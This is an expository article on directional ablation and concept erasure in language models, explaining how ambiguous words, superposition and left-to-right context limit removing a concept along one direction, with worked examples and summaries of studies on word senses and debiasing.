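# Polysemy and context dependence as limits on removing concepts by direction

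## What is removing a concept by direction, and why do ambiguous words matter?

Directional ablation changes a language model's behaviour by editing its internal numbers while it processes text. Researchers choose a concept, find a direction in the space of those numbers that is associated with it, and remove the part of the model's internal state that lies along that direction. The technique needs no retraining, and the edit is one line of arithmetic. But it treats the concept as a single fixed thing, and many words have several meanings that only the surrounding text can distinguish.

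*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs the harmless request to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program, with a request to "kill a person". Suppose someone derives a "killing" direction from violent texts and deletes it. The edit changes the model's internal state for the programmer's request only if that state has a component along the deleted direction. In that case, the model loses part of what it had computed about stopping a program, and the answer gets worse to the extent that later computation depends on that part.

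### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a stored vector for each. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a tokenizer might turn "cat" into the ID 1777. The lookup ignores context, so "bank" starts from the same stored vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

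The model then passes each token's vector through a stack of layers. The list of numbers at one token and one layer is an activation, and in current models it often has more than a thousand entries. Most language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream, from which every later layer reads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the stream after layer k as a sum, here with A for attention and M for the MLP:

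hₖ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₖ + Mₖ)

Here h₀ is the starting vector, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. Context enters through the attention terms. In models that generate text from left to right, attention at one position can draw only on that position and earlier ones, so in "How do I kill a Python process?" the activation at "kill" cannot reflect "Python". The model can combine the two words only at "Python" and later positions. An edit at every position therefore also acts on the activation at "kill", which cannot reflect the later words that disambiguate it.

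### Finding a direction

The simplest recipe is difference in means. Researchers run the model on texts that contain the concept and on texts that do not, average the activations in each set, and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

They then scale v to length one. The direction depends heavily on the choice of texts, because the subtraction cancels only what the two sets have in common. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) chose their texts with unusual care in *The Pain Axis*, which looked for a "pain" direction in 25 open-weight models. They wrote 200 sentences in five categories of pain and five of controls, and most of the controls shared some property with pain, such as fear, anger or a harmless bodily sensation. After subtracting the means, they also removed the directions along which the control sentences varied most. The resulting direction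 separated pain from the controls in every model. On freely worded sentences, it scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Even so, the direction picked up something besides pain. Tagliabue and colleagues found that sentences about painless injuries scored below the painful sentences but above all the other controls. Their evidence concerns a broad concept rather than the senses of a word, but the same thing can happen with "kill". If the comparison texts are recipes and weather reports, the difference in means will include whatever separates violent prose from those texts, possibly including the presence of the word itself. Adding "kill a Python process" to the comparison texts would cancel some of that difference.

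The other common method is to train a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of an activation's entries to predict whether a property is present. The probe's weight vector, scaled to length one, can serve as v. Training picks the weights that best classify the examples, so a probe too can rely on something that merely accompanies the concept.

### Deleting it

Given a direction v of length one, directional ablation replaces each activation h with

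h' = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. Multiplying it by v gives the part of h that lies in that direction, and subtracting this part leaves the rest unchanged. For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the dot product is 2, and h' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. An activation of (4, −3) already has a dot product of zero with v, so the subtraction doesn't change it.

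The formula works for any network with vector activations. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) applies it to a vision model, projecting a probe's direction for spatial depth out of 768-dimensional activations. It repeats the deletion with ten random directions as a control, because damage from deleting the depth direction means little if deleting a random one does as much.

After the component along v is deleted at one layer, later layers can add it back to the stream, because their outputs may contain a new component along v computed from other parts of the activation or from other tokens. Researchers therefore often project at every layer. *LEACE* (2023) introduces a related procedure, "concept scrubbing", which uses a more elaborate formula to erase a concept from every layer while changing the activations as little as possible. Projecting at every layer removes the concept more thoroughly, but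 it also creates more places where the edit can remove information needed to process a harmless sentence.

Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction to each activation, h' = h + αv, where α sets the strength and sign. With a fixed α, every activation shifts by the same amount, so steering away from "killing" would also shift the Python request's activations, even if they had no component along v. Ablation changes an activation only in proportion to its existing component along v, which makes it look safer for ambiguous words.

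Zero, though, is not always a neutral value. The activations with and without the concept may both lie on the same side of it, and then ablation moves all of them somewhere the model rarely goes. Affine editing avoids this by setting the component to a chosen value b:

h' = h − (h·v)v + bv

### Why researchers remove directions

One reason to remove a concept is to reduce bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen job candidates whose résumés differed in signals of race or gender. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, despite instructions not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions by difference in means, with an added rescaling step, and edited the activations at each layer. Plain ablation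 badly damaged some models, including Gemma-3, which could no longer produce valid answers, so they switched to affine editing, with b at the midpoint between the two groups. This reduced the gaps to under 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all cases.

General ability fell only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1 to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. But race and gender are broad concepts, and an average exam score is a poor way to detect damage to a particular word. It cannot show whether a model that has lost a direction for "white" as a racial category still handles "white" as a colour.

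Another motive is to remove hazardous knowledge. Barez and colleagues describe methods that aim to suppress what a model has learned about a subject such as biological toxins. Some of these methods edit the model's weights instead of its activations, but they must still identify the internal features that belong to the subject. The target here is a whole topic, and doctors and biologists also use much of that knowledge.

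Researchers also delete directions to learn what a model relies on. *LEACE* uses erasure to measure how much language models depend on part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If performance drops without that information, the model was presumably using it. This inference holds only if the deletion worked. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that removing a single direction usually does not delete the information. Jiang trained small models on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, projected out the direction a probe had found, and trained a new probe on the edited activations. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested.

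In a toy example from the same paper, an activation stores a quantity y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still recover y, but performance collapses if the rest of the model uses the first entry. Jiang observed this pattern in the bracket task, where one deletion reduced a model's accuracy by close to a third while the new probe's accuracy did not fall. A better test was to delete directions one after another until no linear probe could beat chance. Removing all of them together lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 0.71 and 0.89, while random deletions of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03.

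The experiments used small models and artificial tasks and did not involve word senses, but they show that an ablation can damage a model without removing its target. Anyone who deletes a "killing" direction therefore has to check separately whether the violent sense is gone and whether the harmless sense is still there.

### The assumption behind the method

Removing a concept by direction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. In its strong form, the hypothesis covers all concepts, so an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. The weak form covers only some concepts. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) regard the strong form as refuted by counterexamples such as the days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle.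 They find the weak form hard to test because its defenders can respond to any counterexample by saying that the hypothesis doesn't cover that concept.

Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to one model, one layer, one concept and one set of texts. An early study of a model trained on the board game Othello shows why the choice of concept matters. Probes that sorted the stones into black and white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes that sorted them into "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The choice of texts also matters. GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, solved 75% of analogy puzzles such as "king is to queen" on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues also separate two claims that researchers often conflate: that a probe can recover a concept from an activation, and that the model uses the concept to produce its output. *The Linear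 Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, each with a different definition of which representations are the same.

The assumption that matters most for ambiguous words is what Braun calls universality, which holds that a concept's direction is the same in every context and even in every language. The standard example is that "actor" minus "actress" gives roughly the same direction as "husband" minus "wife" and as the German "Mann" minus "Frau". A good probe score on one dataset can show only that a direction tracks a concept in some contexts, which is not enough to establish universality. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states a similar premise as the "fixed-direction assumption", under which h·v rises and falls with the presence of the property.

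Ablating v at every token of every text assumes universality. It also assumes the converse, that nothing else worth keeping lies along v. Braun lists a version of this as a separate, more demanding condition, that the directions of different concepts are perpendicular, so changing one doesn't change the others. If both conditions held for "killing", the Python request would have no component along v, and ablation wouldn't affect it. The method can go wrong if v represents "causing death" in a crime report but something closer to "bringing to an end" in a programming manual, or if v represents the same thing everywhere but the direction for ending a program has a component along it.

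### Three ways for uses to overlap

In homonymy, one word form has unrelated senses, such as the bank of a river and a bank that lends money. The two senses share a spelling and a starting vector, but because their meanings are unrelated, a model's later vectors for them need not stay close.

Other words have related senses. Killing a person, killing a process and killing time all involve bringing something to an end, and a model could sensibly represent this shared part once. Deleting it would then harm all three senses. In its strict linguistic use, "polysemy" refers only to related senses like these. Writers on language models tend to use it for any word with several senses; Braun, for instance, lists "bank" and "ring" as examples.

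In dual use, the words have the same sense and only the purpose differs. A nurse and a poisoner can use exactly the same words to ask which dose of a drug is lethal. "Kill weeds", another phrase from Röttger and colleagues, is similar because "kill" has its ordinary sense of causing death, but the object of the verb shows that the request is harmless. The question about the lethal dose contains no such clue. Even a method that separated word senses perfectly could not tell the nurse's request from the poisoner's without information from outside the sentence about who is asking and why.

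### Polysemous words and polysemantic neurons

Polysemy, a property of words, is different from polysemanticity, a property of neurons in a particular trained network. A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Barez and colleagues add the condition that changing the neuron's activation must affect the behaviour associated with each of them. Neither property implies the other. A model could have a separate neuron for each sense of "bank", and one neuron could respond both to the word "oxygen" and to closing brackets, neither of which is ambiguous.

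Polysemantic neurons are one reason researchers work with directions, since a direction can combine many neurons and may match a concept better than any single neuron does. A common explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly.

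## How can one vector hold several meanings of a word?

A static embedding gives each word a single vector, the same in every sentence. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn the vectors by tracking which words occur near each other in a large body of text, so words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. In a transformer, later layers adjust a word's vector to its context. Static embeddings have no such layers, so the one vector for "bank" has to represent both a riverbank and a lender. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, considers static embeddings an unusually good default for the scientific analysis of meaning because their geometry is easy to inspect, but describes the meaning in such a vector as partly an average over contexts.

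The averaging also distorts the space around an ambiguous word. The survey *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (2018) illustrates this with "mouse". Words for rodents and words for computer parts are each related to one of its meanings, so training pulls the two groups towards each other although they have little else in common.

### A weighted sum of senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what kind of average this is. Their example is "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act:

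v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …

The sense vectors on the right are hypothetical. They are the vectors that training would produce if someone had first gone through the whole corpus and labelled every "tie" with its sense. For a word with two senses that occur f₁ and f₂ times, the weights are the senses' shares of the occurrences:

v ≈ [f₁/(f₁ + f₂)]v₁ + [f₂/(f₁ + f₂)]v₂

The proof assumes a very simple model of text that ignores grammar and word order. Each short window of text has a topic vector c, drawn at random from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The words in the window appear independently, each with probability proportional to exp(c·v), where v is the word's vector. The proof also assumes that the normalizing constant depends almost entirely on the length of c, and its result holds in the limit of a very long corpus.

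Under these assumptions, a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. If 70% of the occurrences of "bank" concern lending and 30% concern rivers, that average is 0.7 times the lending average plus 0.3 times the river average. A linear transformation keeps those weights, so the vector for "bank" is approximately 0.7 times its lending vector plus 0.3 times its river vector.

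Arora and colleagues tested the formula with invented words. They replaced both words in each of several random pairs with one new word throughout Wikipedia and trained a vector for each new word. They compared these vectors with the predicted sums by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With ten pairs and GloVe vectors, the similarity was 0.91. It was still 0.77 when invented words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. For real ambiguous words, they built sense vectors from dictionary definitions and example sentences, then measured how close each word's vector was to the space spanned by its sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector in 300 dimensions and three random senses. This supports the claim that a word's vector is some combination of its sense vectors, but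 it doesn't test the weights.

### Recovering the senses

Knowing that a vector is a sum does not reveal its parts, because infinitely many combinations of vectors add up to the same total. Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by making all words share one dictionary of directions. Their method, sparse coding, looks for unit vectors A₁, …, Aₘ such that every word's vector is approximately a sum of only a few of them:

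v = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₘAₘ + error

They allowed each word at most five nonzero coefficients and found that about 2,000 directions worked best. The method chooses the directions and coefficients together to minimize the total squared error. Each direction tends to match a narrow topic, which can stand in for a sense. For "tie", the five directions lay near words for clothes, sports seasons, match scores, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera direction is a mistake, and such mistakes were common in the last one or two directions for a word. Allowing more than five coefficients made this worse, since the extra ones were too small to distinguish from noise.

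A test of the method used 200 ambiguous words with 704 dictionary senses, each described by eight related words. The program was given a word and 20 candidate senses, most of them belonging to other words, and had to pick out the word's true senses. When it returned four senses per word, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well. A word's vector therefore retains a good deal of information about its separate senses, although the recovery is far from complete.

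### How a rare sense disappears

Suppose the lending and river senses of "bank" have perpendicular unit vectors, l and r. If lending accounts for 70% of occurrences, the word's vector is 0.7l + 0.3r, which has a cosine of 0.92 with l and 0.39 with r. In a corpus of financial news, the split might be 98 to 2, making the vector 0.98l + 0.02r and reducing its cosine with r to 0.02. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.06, so "bank" would look no more related to rivers than an arbitrary word.

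The formula's own error can also be larger than a rare sense's share of the vector. In the ten-pair test with GloVe, the squared error averaged 0.29 of the squared length of the predicted vector. Spread evenly over 300 dimensions, an error of that size has a typical component of about 0.03 in any given direction, more than the 0.02 left for rivers. Deleting l would therefore leave mostly error in the 98–2 vector, though it would leave a usable river sense in the 70–30 vector.

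Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, found the same pattern in real word vectors. They used Wikipedia links to label nouns with 34 broad classes, so that "apple" counted as both a food and an organization, and trained classifiers to detect each class from the word's vector alone. The classifiers found frequent senses well and rare ones poorly. The researchers also trained a separate vector for each sense and added these up in two ways. On a scale where 1 is perfect, 300-dimensional vectors gave these scores with the best classifier:

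| Vector given to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary word vector | 0.787 |
| Sum of sense vectors weighted by frequency | 0.752 |
| Sum of sense vectors with equal weights | 0.832 |

The equal-weight sum is also a single vector of the same size, so limited size cannot explain all of the ordinary vector's errors. Weighting the sum by frequency lowered its score to slightly below that of ordinary vectors, which shows that the formula is approximate.

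Losing rare senses did little harm to performance on five common language-processing datasets, which Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues attribute to the tasks needing only frequent senses. Such benchmarks would therefore do little to reveal whether an edit had destroyed a rare sense.

### Superposition of features

Superposition, mentioned earlier as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, is another way for one vector to hold many things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks that compress a list of features x into a shorter list h and then try to reconstruct x:

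h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset. At most n vectors can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number that can be *nearly* perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Nearly perpendicular directions still overlap, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

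Whether a network stores more features than it has dimensions depends on sparsity, meaning how often a feature is zero. A network with two dimensions, trained on five features that were always active, kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

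An idealized pentagon of five feature directions shows why sparsity helps. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while other pairs have a dot product of −0.81. If one feature is active with strength 1, the reading for each neighbour is 0.31 instead of 0. An offset of −0.31 followed by ReLU removes these false readings and the negative ones. The offset also lowers the correct reading, but the network compensates by lengthening its vectors. If both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, that feature's reading is 0.62, which the offset cancels only partly. Such errors are rare when each feature is zero 90% of the time, because two or more of the five are then active together in only about 8% of cases.

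In larger spaces, individual overlaps are smaller, but more of them add up. Svozil (2026), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, estimates the typical total interference from k active features with random directions in d dimensions as √(k/d). For 40 active features and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.1, compared with 1 for the feature being read. This estimate is an average, and the interference can be much larger when the overlaps all have the same sign.

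Not every feature gets a direction. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a follow-up in which all features are equally important, networks could still leave some features out while the rest overlapped. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that toy networks tend to represent frequent features better, and that the length of a feature's vector is usually close to 1 or 0. A rare feature may therefore not be represented at all, whereas a rare sense of a word still contributes to a static word vector in proportion to its frequency.

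Which features share space also depends on which occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks kept features that occur together perpendicular where possible, and gave features that never occur together opposite directions. A language model might store two senses of a word in opposite directions too, since one occurrence of "bank" seldom has both senses. If it stored them as v and −v, directional ablation would delete both, because it removes everything along the line through v. That language models store senses this way is a conjecture, and Elhage and colleagues are much less confident that their geometric results carry over to real networks than that superposition does. They also report that neurons in early MLP layers are often extremely polysemantic, possibly because those layers separate rare readings of a single token, such as "die" in English and in German.

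### Two meanings of "superposition"

Arora and colleagues also call their sum of senses "superposition", but it differs from superposition of features. In their sum, the coefficients are frequencies in the training text. They are the same in every sentence, so the river sense contributes to "bank" even in a mortgage contract. The sum also doesn't depend on a shortage of dimensions. A word with two senses in 300 dimensions still has an averaged vector, and its sense vectors can be at any angle to each other. In superposition of features, the coefficients change with the input, and most are zero at any moment. The features overlap because the network has more features than dimensions.

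The dictionary that Arora and colleagues found has about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular to each other. Subtracting the lending sense from the static vector for "bank" changes the word equally in all its uses, because they all share that vector. Deleting a feature's direction inside a network can also weaken unrelated features, but only where those features are active and their directions overlap with the deleted one.

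### Changing the sense in an image generator

White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, tried to edit one sense out of an ambiguous word in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts. Its text encoder, CLIP, is a transformer, so the vector for "bat" already reflects some context. Image generators sometimes draw both senses of a word at once, such as a baseball bat and the animal, and White and Cotterell suspected that the encoder outputs a sum of the two.

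Averaging the encodings of two unrelated prompts, such as "dog" and "lake", produced images that showed both things 41.5% of the time, but this figure covers only pairs already known to produce such images. Averaging "cat" and "dog" instead produced a hybrid animal, possibly because their representations overlap.

For the sense edit, they wrote five to eight sets of sentences per word. Each set had an ambiguous version and one version for each sense, such as "a bat in a box", "a fruit bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a store". They derived a vector for each sense, v₁ and v₂, from the differences between the encodings. To move a word towards its second sense, they removed everything in the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂, then added the part of v₂ perpendicular to v₁, rescaled to the length of v₂.

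The test used 30 images for each version of 14 prompts, or 420 images per version. The number showing only the first sense rose from 212 to 369 when the edit favoured that sense, and the number showing only the second rose from 169 to 359 when the edit favoured the second. Before the edit, all 30 images for "a bat" showed the animal. After the edit towards sport, 16 showed only sports equipment, 8 showed both senses, 2 showed only the animal and 4 showed neither.

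The experiment tests word senses directly and shows that a few directions can control which sense appears. It cannot show how well the second sense would survive deletion alone, because the edit restored that sense to full strength. It also doesn't establish that the encoder stores a weighted sum. White and Cotterell point out that the encoding splits into a part in the plane of the two sense vectors and a remainder, but any vector can be split that way. They also found that encodings of ambiguous sentences usually had negative dot products with both sense directions, whereas a simple sum with positive weights would give positive ones.

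### Removing gender, and the case of "grandfather"

Removing meanings from word vectors by projection is older than current language models. *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (Widdows, 2003) applied orthogonality to negation. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) set out to remove gender stereotypes from word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and it gives an early and clear statement of what an ambiguous word can lose in such edits.

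The difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" does not reliably capture gender, because "man" can also mean people in general, serve as an exclamation ("oh man!") or act as a verb ("man the station"). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined the differences of ten pairs, including "she" and "he", and took the direction along which these varied most. They then edited the vectors in two steps. "Neutralize" removes the gender component from the vectors of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescales them to length one. "Equalize" adjusts gendered pairs, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", so that every neutral word is equally close to both members.

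The loss in the "grandfather" example comes from equalizing. To grandfather a regulation is to exempt existing cases from a new rule, and "grandmother" has no such sense. Suppose that, outside the gender direction, the vector for "grandmother" is s and the vector for "grandfather" is s + e, where e carries the exemption sense. Equalizing replaces both with their average, s + e/2, so half of e is removed from "grandfather" and added to "grandmother". The two vectors then differ only in their gender components, which are opposite. A neutral word such as "regulation" has the same dot product with both, which removes one reason for a language model using these vectors to rate "grandfather a regulation" as more likely than "grandmother a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues described this drawback but did not measure it. They also offered a softer edit that preserves more of the original geometry,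 but it removed less of the bias.

Deleting the gender direction causes a problem for ambiguous words such as "nursing", an example from the same paper. The word can mean a profession, which is gender-neutral, or breastfeeding, which is not. Because both senses share one vector, deleting the direction removes gender from breastfeeding, while keeping it leaves the stereotype in the profession. When a dictionary listed several senses of a word, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the most frequent one to help decide whether the word was gendered, which can misclassify the rarer sense.

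On standard tests, the edits seemed to reduce stereotyping with almost no loss of performance. The share of automatically generated analogies that most raters judged stereotypical fell from 19% to 6%, while the score on an analogy benchmark stayed at 57.0 and two word-similarity scores changed by less than half a point. None of these tests checked the senses of a word separately. *Sense Embeddings are also Biased* (2022) notes that existing datasets for measuring bias also ignored multiple senses, and its own tests showed social bias in sense vectors too.

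### What removal does to the surrounding space

A decade later, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, measured how word embeddings change as more gender directions are deleted. In GloVe, word2vec and FastText, they ranked directions by how much of the variation between gendered word pairs each captured. The leading direction accounted for about 48%, the top five for nearly 80% and the top ten for more than 93%. Deleting the leading direction alone reduced the average gender component of neutral words almost to zero. But scores on a test of whether groups of words sit closer to male or female terms changed slowly and irregularly, even after further deletions, so much of the association evidently lay outside the leading direction.

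The vectors moved further from their original positions with each deletion. This was inevitable because deleting perpendicular directions u₁, …, uₖ moves a vector v by a squared distance of (v·u₁)² + … + (v·uₖ)², which can only grow with k. The share of each word's nearest neighbours that stayed the same also declined overall, which is more informative because it shows that relations between words changed too. Kresin and colleagues did not test individual senses, and a word's nearest neighbours reveal little about its rare senses. In the 98–2 example, nearly all the neighbours of "bank" would be financial words, and these could remain its neighbours even if the river sense disappeared.

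Editing the starting vectors that language models assign to words has similar side effects. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, defined directions by pairs of opposites such as "kind" and "cruel". Shifting words along one direction also moved them along others, in proportion to the cosine similarity between the directions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this to the behaviour of two models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and finds that the alignment between two directions strongly predicts how much an edit to one affects the other. The side effects were much smaller in the larger model, but so were the intended effects. This is better evidence that the larger model is harder to steer than that its concepts are better separated. Both studies test broad scales of meaning such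 as kindness, not the senses of a single word.

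## What do the senses of a word share inside a transformer?

A transformer computes a new activation for "bank" in every sentence, so the lending sense and the river sense no longer have to share one vector. But both senses still start from the same lookup vector, and the layers only add to it. The similarity between two uses of the word depends on how large the context-dependent additions are compared with the parts that are the same in both.

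### How context enters the vector

At position j, an attention head outputs a weighted average over the positions up to j. Duan, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Backward Attention without Additional Training*, write it as a sum, where αᵢⱼ is the weight that position j gives to position i:

oⱼ = α₁ⱼv₁ + α₂ⱼv₂ + … + αⱼⱼvⱼ

Each v is a "value" vector that the head computes from the activation at that position. To set the weights, the head also computes a "query" vector q for position j and a "key" vector k for every position up to j, each with d entries:

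αᵢⱼ = exp(qⱼ·kᵢ/√d) / [exp(qⱼ·k₁/√d) + … + exp(qⱼ·kⱼ/√d)]

The weights add up to 1, and the position whose key best matches the query gets the most.

Suppose that a head in the first layer, at "bank", gives a weight of 0.1 to "the", 0.6 to the word just before "bank" and 0.3 to "bank" itself. After this step, the activations in "the river bank" and "the savings bank" are

h₁ = s + 0.6v(river)

h₂ = s + 0.6v(savings)

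The shared part s contains the lookup vector for "bank" and the contributions from "the" and from "bank" itself. A real layer has many heads, and their weights would differ somewhat between the two phrases, but the activations still differ only through what the other words contributed. Later layers can amplify that difference and compute new things from it. The lookup vector remains in both sums unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

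The cosine between two activations gives a rough idea of how much they share. If the shared part s and the two context-dependent parts are all perpendicular, and the context-dependent parts have the same length u, then

cosine = |s|² / (|s|² + u²)

Under those assumptions, a cosine of 0.5 means that half of each activation's squared length is common to both uses.

Grindrod (2024) argues in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that transformers combine two competing views from the philosophy of language. One view holds that an ambiguous word has a core representation that context adjusts, and the other that its meaning varies continuously from use to use. Grindrod's reason is that transformers store one vector per word but produce contextual versions of it.

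### Words that come too late

In most current language models, a causal mask sets each token's attention weight on every later position to zero. This is why the activation at "kill" in the earlier example could not reflect "Python", which came later.

In a left-to-right transformer, adding layers does not separate two senses of a word if the text up to that word is the same. Take "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was insolvent". The lookup vectors up to "bank" are identical in the two sentences, so the first layer's outputs at those positions are identical, and the same holds for every later layer. No edit at the position of "bank" could therefore remove one sense and keep the other, whatever direction the researchers chose. The activations first differ at the last word, where the model can combine "muddy" or "insolvent" with what came before.

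One way around the mask is to give the model the text twice, so that every token in the second copy has the whole first copy to its left. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) did this with Mistral-7B in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* and found that the vectors for identical opening words then reflected how each sentence continued. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) uses the same method to label individual tokens.

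The results are less encouraging for ambiguous words. Duan and colleagues tested several 7-billion-parameter models on Chinese words, 300 of them in one dataset, with four sentences per word. The word had the same meaning in three of the sentences, and the task was to use its vectors to identify the exception. Taking the vector from the second copy made performance worse. Performance improved only when they also added the vectors of later tokens, weighted by attention, to the word's own. A model can evidently have access to the disambiguating text without storing the resolved meaning at the ambiguous word.

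### How the uses of a word cluster

Much of the early evidence on contextual vectors comes from BERT, a 2018 transformer that has no causal mask and so can use the text on both sides of a word. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared BERT with GPT-2, which reads left to right, and ELMo, an older design. The main measure was the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences. Vectors in these models lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine. In GPT-2's last layer, the average for two random words was close to 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words from this measure.

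After this correction, a word's vectors grew less alike in higher layers but remained more alike than the vectors of different words. The best single direction for a word accounted for less than 5% of the variation in its vectors on average, so no static vector could replace them. The shared part may still be larger than 5%, because the correction also removes what all words have in common. Some of the most variable vectors belonged to words such as "the" and "of", which are hardly ambiguous. The variation in a word's vectors therefore depends more on the variety of its contexts than on its number of dictionary senses, and the models do not simply choose one of a few stored sense vectors.

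In some models, a word's senses occupy different regions of the vector space. Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, plotted six senses of "bank" and found clear clusters for some of them in BERT, weaker separation in ELMo and almost none in Flair. They also labelled each use of an ambiguous word with the sense of the labelled example with the nearest vector. With BERT, this scored 76% and 79% on two standard tests, compared with 55% and 59% for always choosing the most frequent sense. It worked less well when the labelled examples came from a different kind of text, because the nearest example could then be a sentence with a similar structure but a different sense.

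In *Shades of meaning*, Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023) compared "bark", a homonym, with "shade", which has many related senses. They took 500 passages for each word and labelled its sense in each passage by its Italian translation, which gave two labels for "bark" and 14 for "shade". In the last layer of a large BERT model, two uses of "bark" had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 when they had the same meaning and 0.49 when they had different meanings. For "shade", the figures were 0.55 and 0.51. A simple classifier identified the sense of "bark" 94% of the time and that of "shade" 74%.

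By the rough reading of the cosine above, the vectors for a dog's bark and a tree's bark share about half of their squared length, although unrelated words would share some of that too. A classifier can still tell the two senses apart easily by combining small differences across 1,024 dimensions. The senses of an ambiguous word can therefore be distinguishable even when they mostly overlap, and related senses overlap slightly more.

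### Which heads and layers separate the senses

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, traced the step in which attention brings in the disambiguating word. They used pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They left out their dataset's ambiguous verbs because the cue came after the verb ("broke the promise") and the Pythia models they studied process text from left to right. For each pair, they compared the distance between the ambiguous word's two activations with how closely related people judged its two uses to be. Distance explained 15% of the variation in the human ratings in the smallest model (14 million parameters), 52% in a 410-million-parameter model, and 60% in the best model (6.9 billion).

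One attention head in the smallest model gave an average weight of 0.76 to the word that settled the meaning, but it was largely attending to whatever word came immediately before. When Rivière and Trott changed the sentence to "the friendly sort of lamb", the head put most of its weight on "of". Another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". When the clue was a verb instead of an adjective, almost entirely different heads attended to it. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that attended to the clue in all these positions and parts of speech.

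Rivière and Trott then disabled heads by zeroing the matrices that produce their queries and keys. In the smallest model, disabling the two candidate heads removed about a fifth more of the disambiguation score than disabling other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, disabling the most consistent heads had a tiny effect on average and none in the best-scoring layer, presumably because other heads do overlapping work. Disambiguation in larger models therefore does not depend on a single step that an edit could reliably control.

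Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed the senses through the layers of larger and newer models. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between residual-stream activations for the same word in two sentences, and grouped the layers into early, middle and late. The figures below are for homonyms, with averages for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models:

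| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

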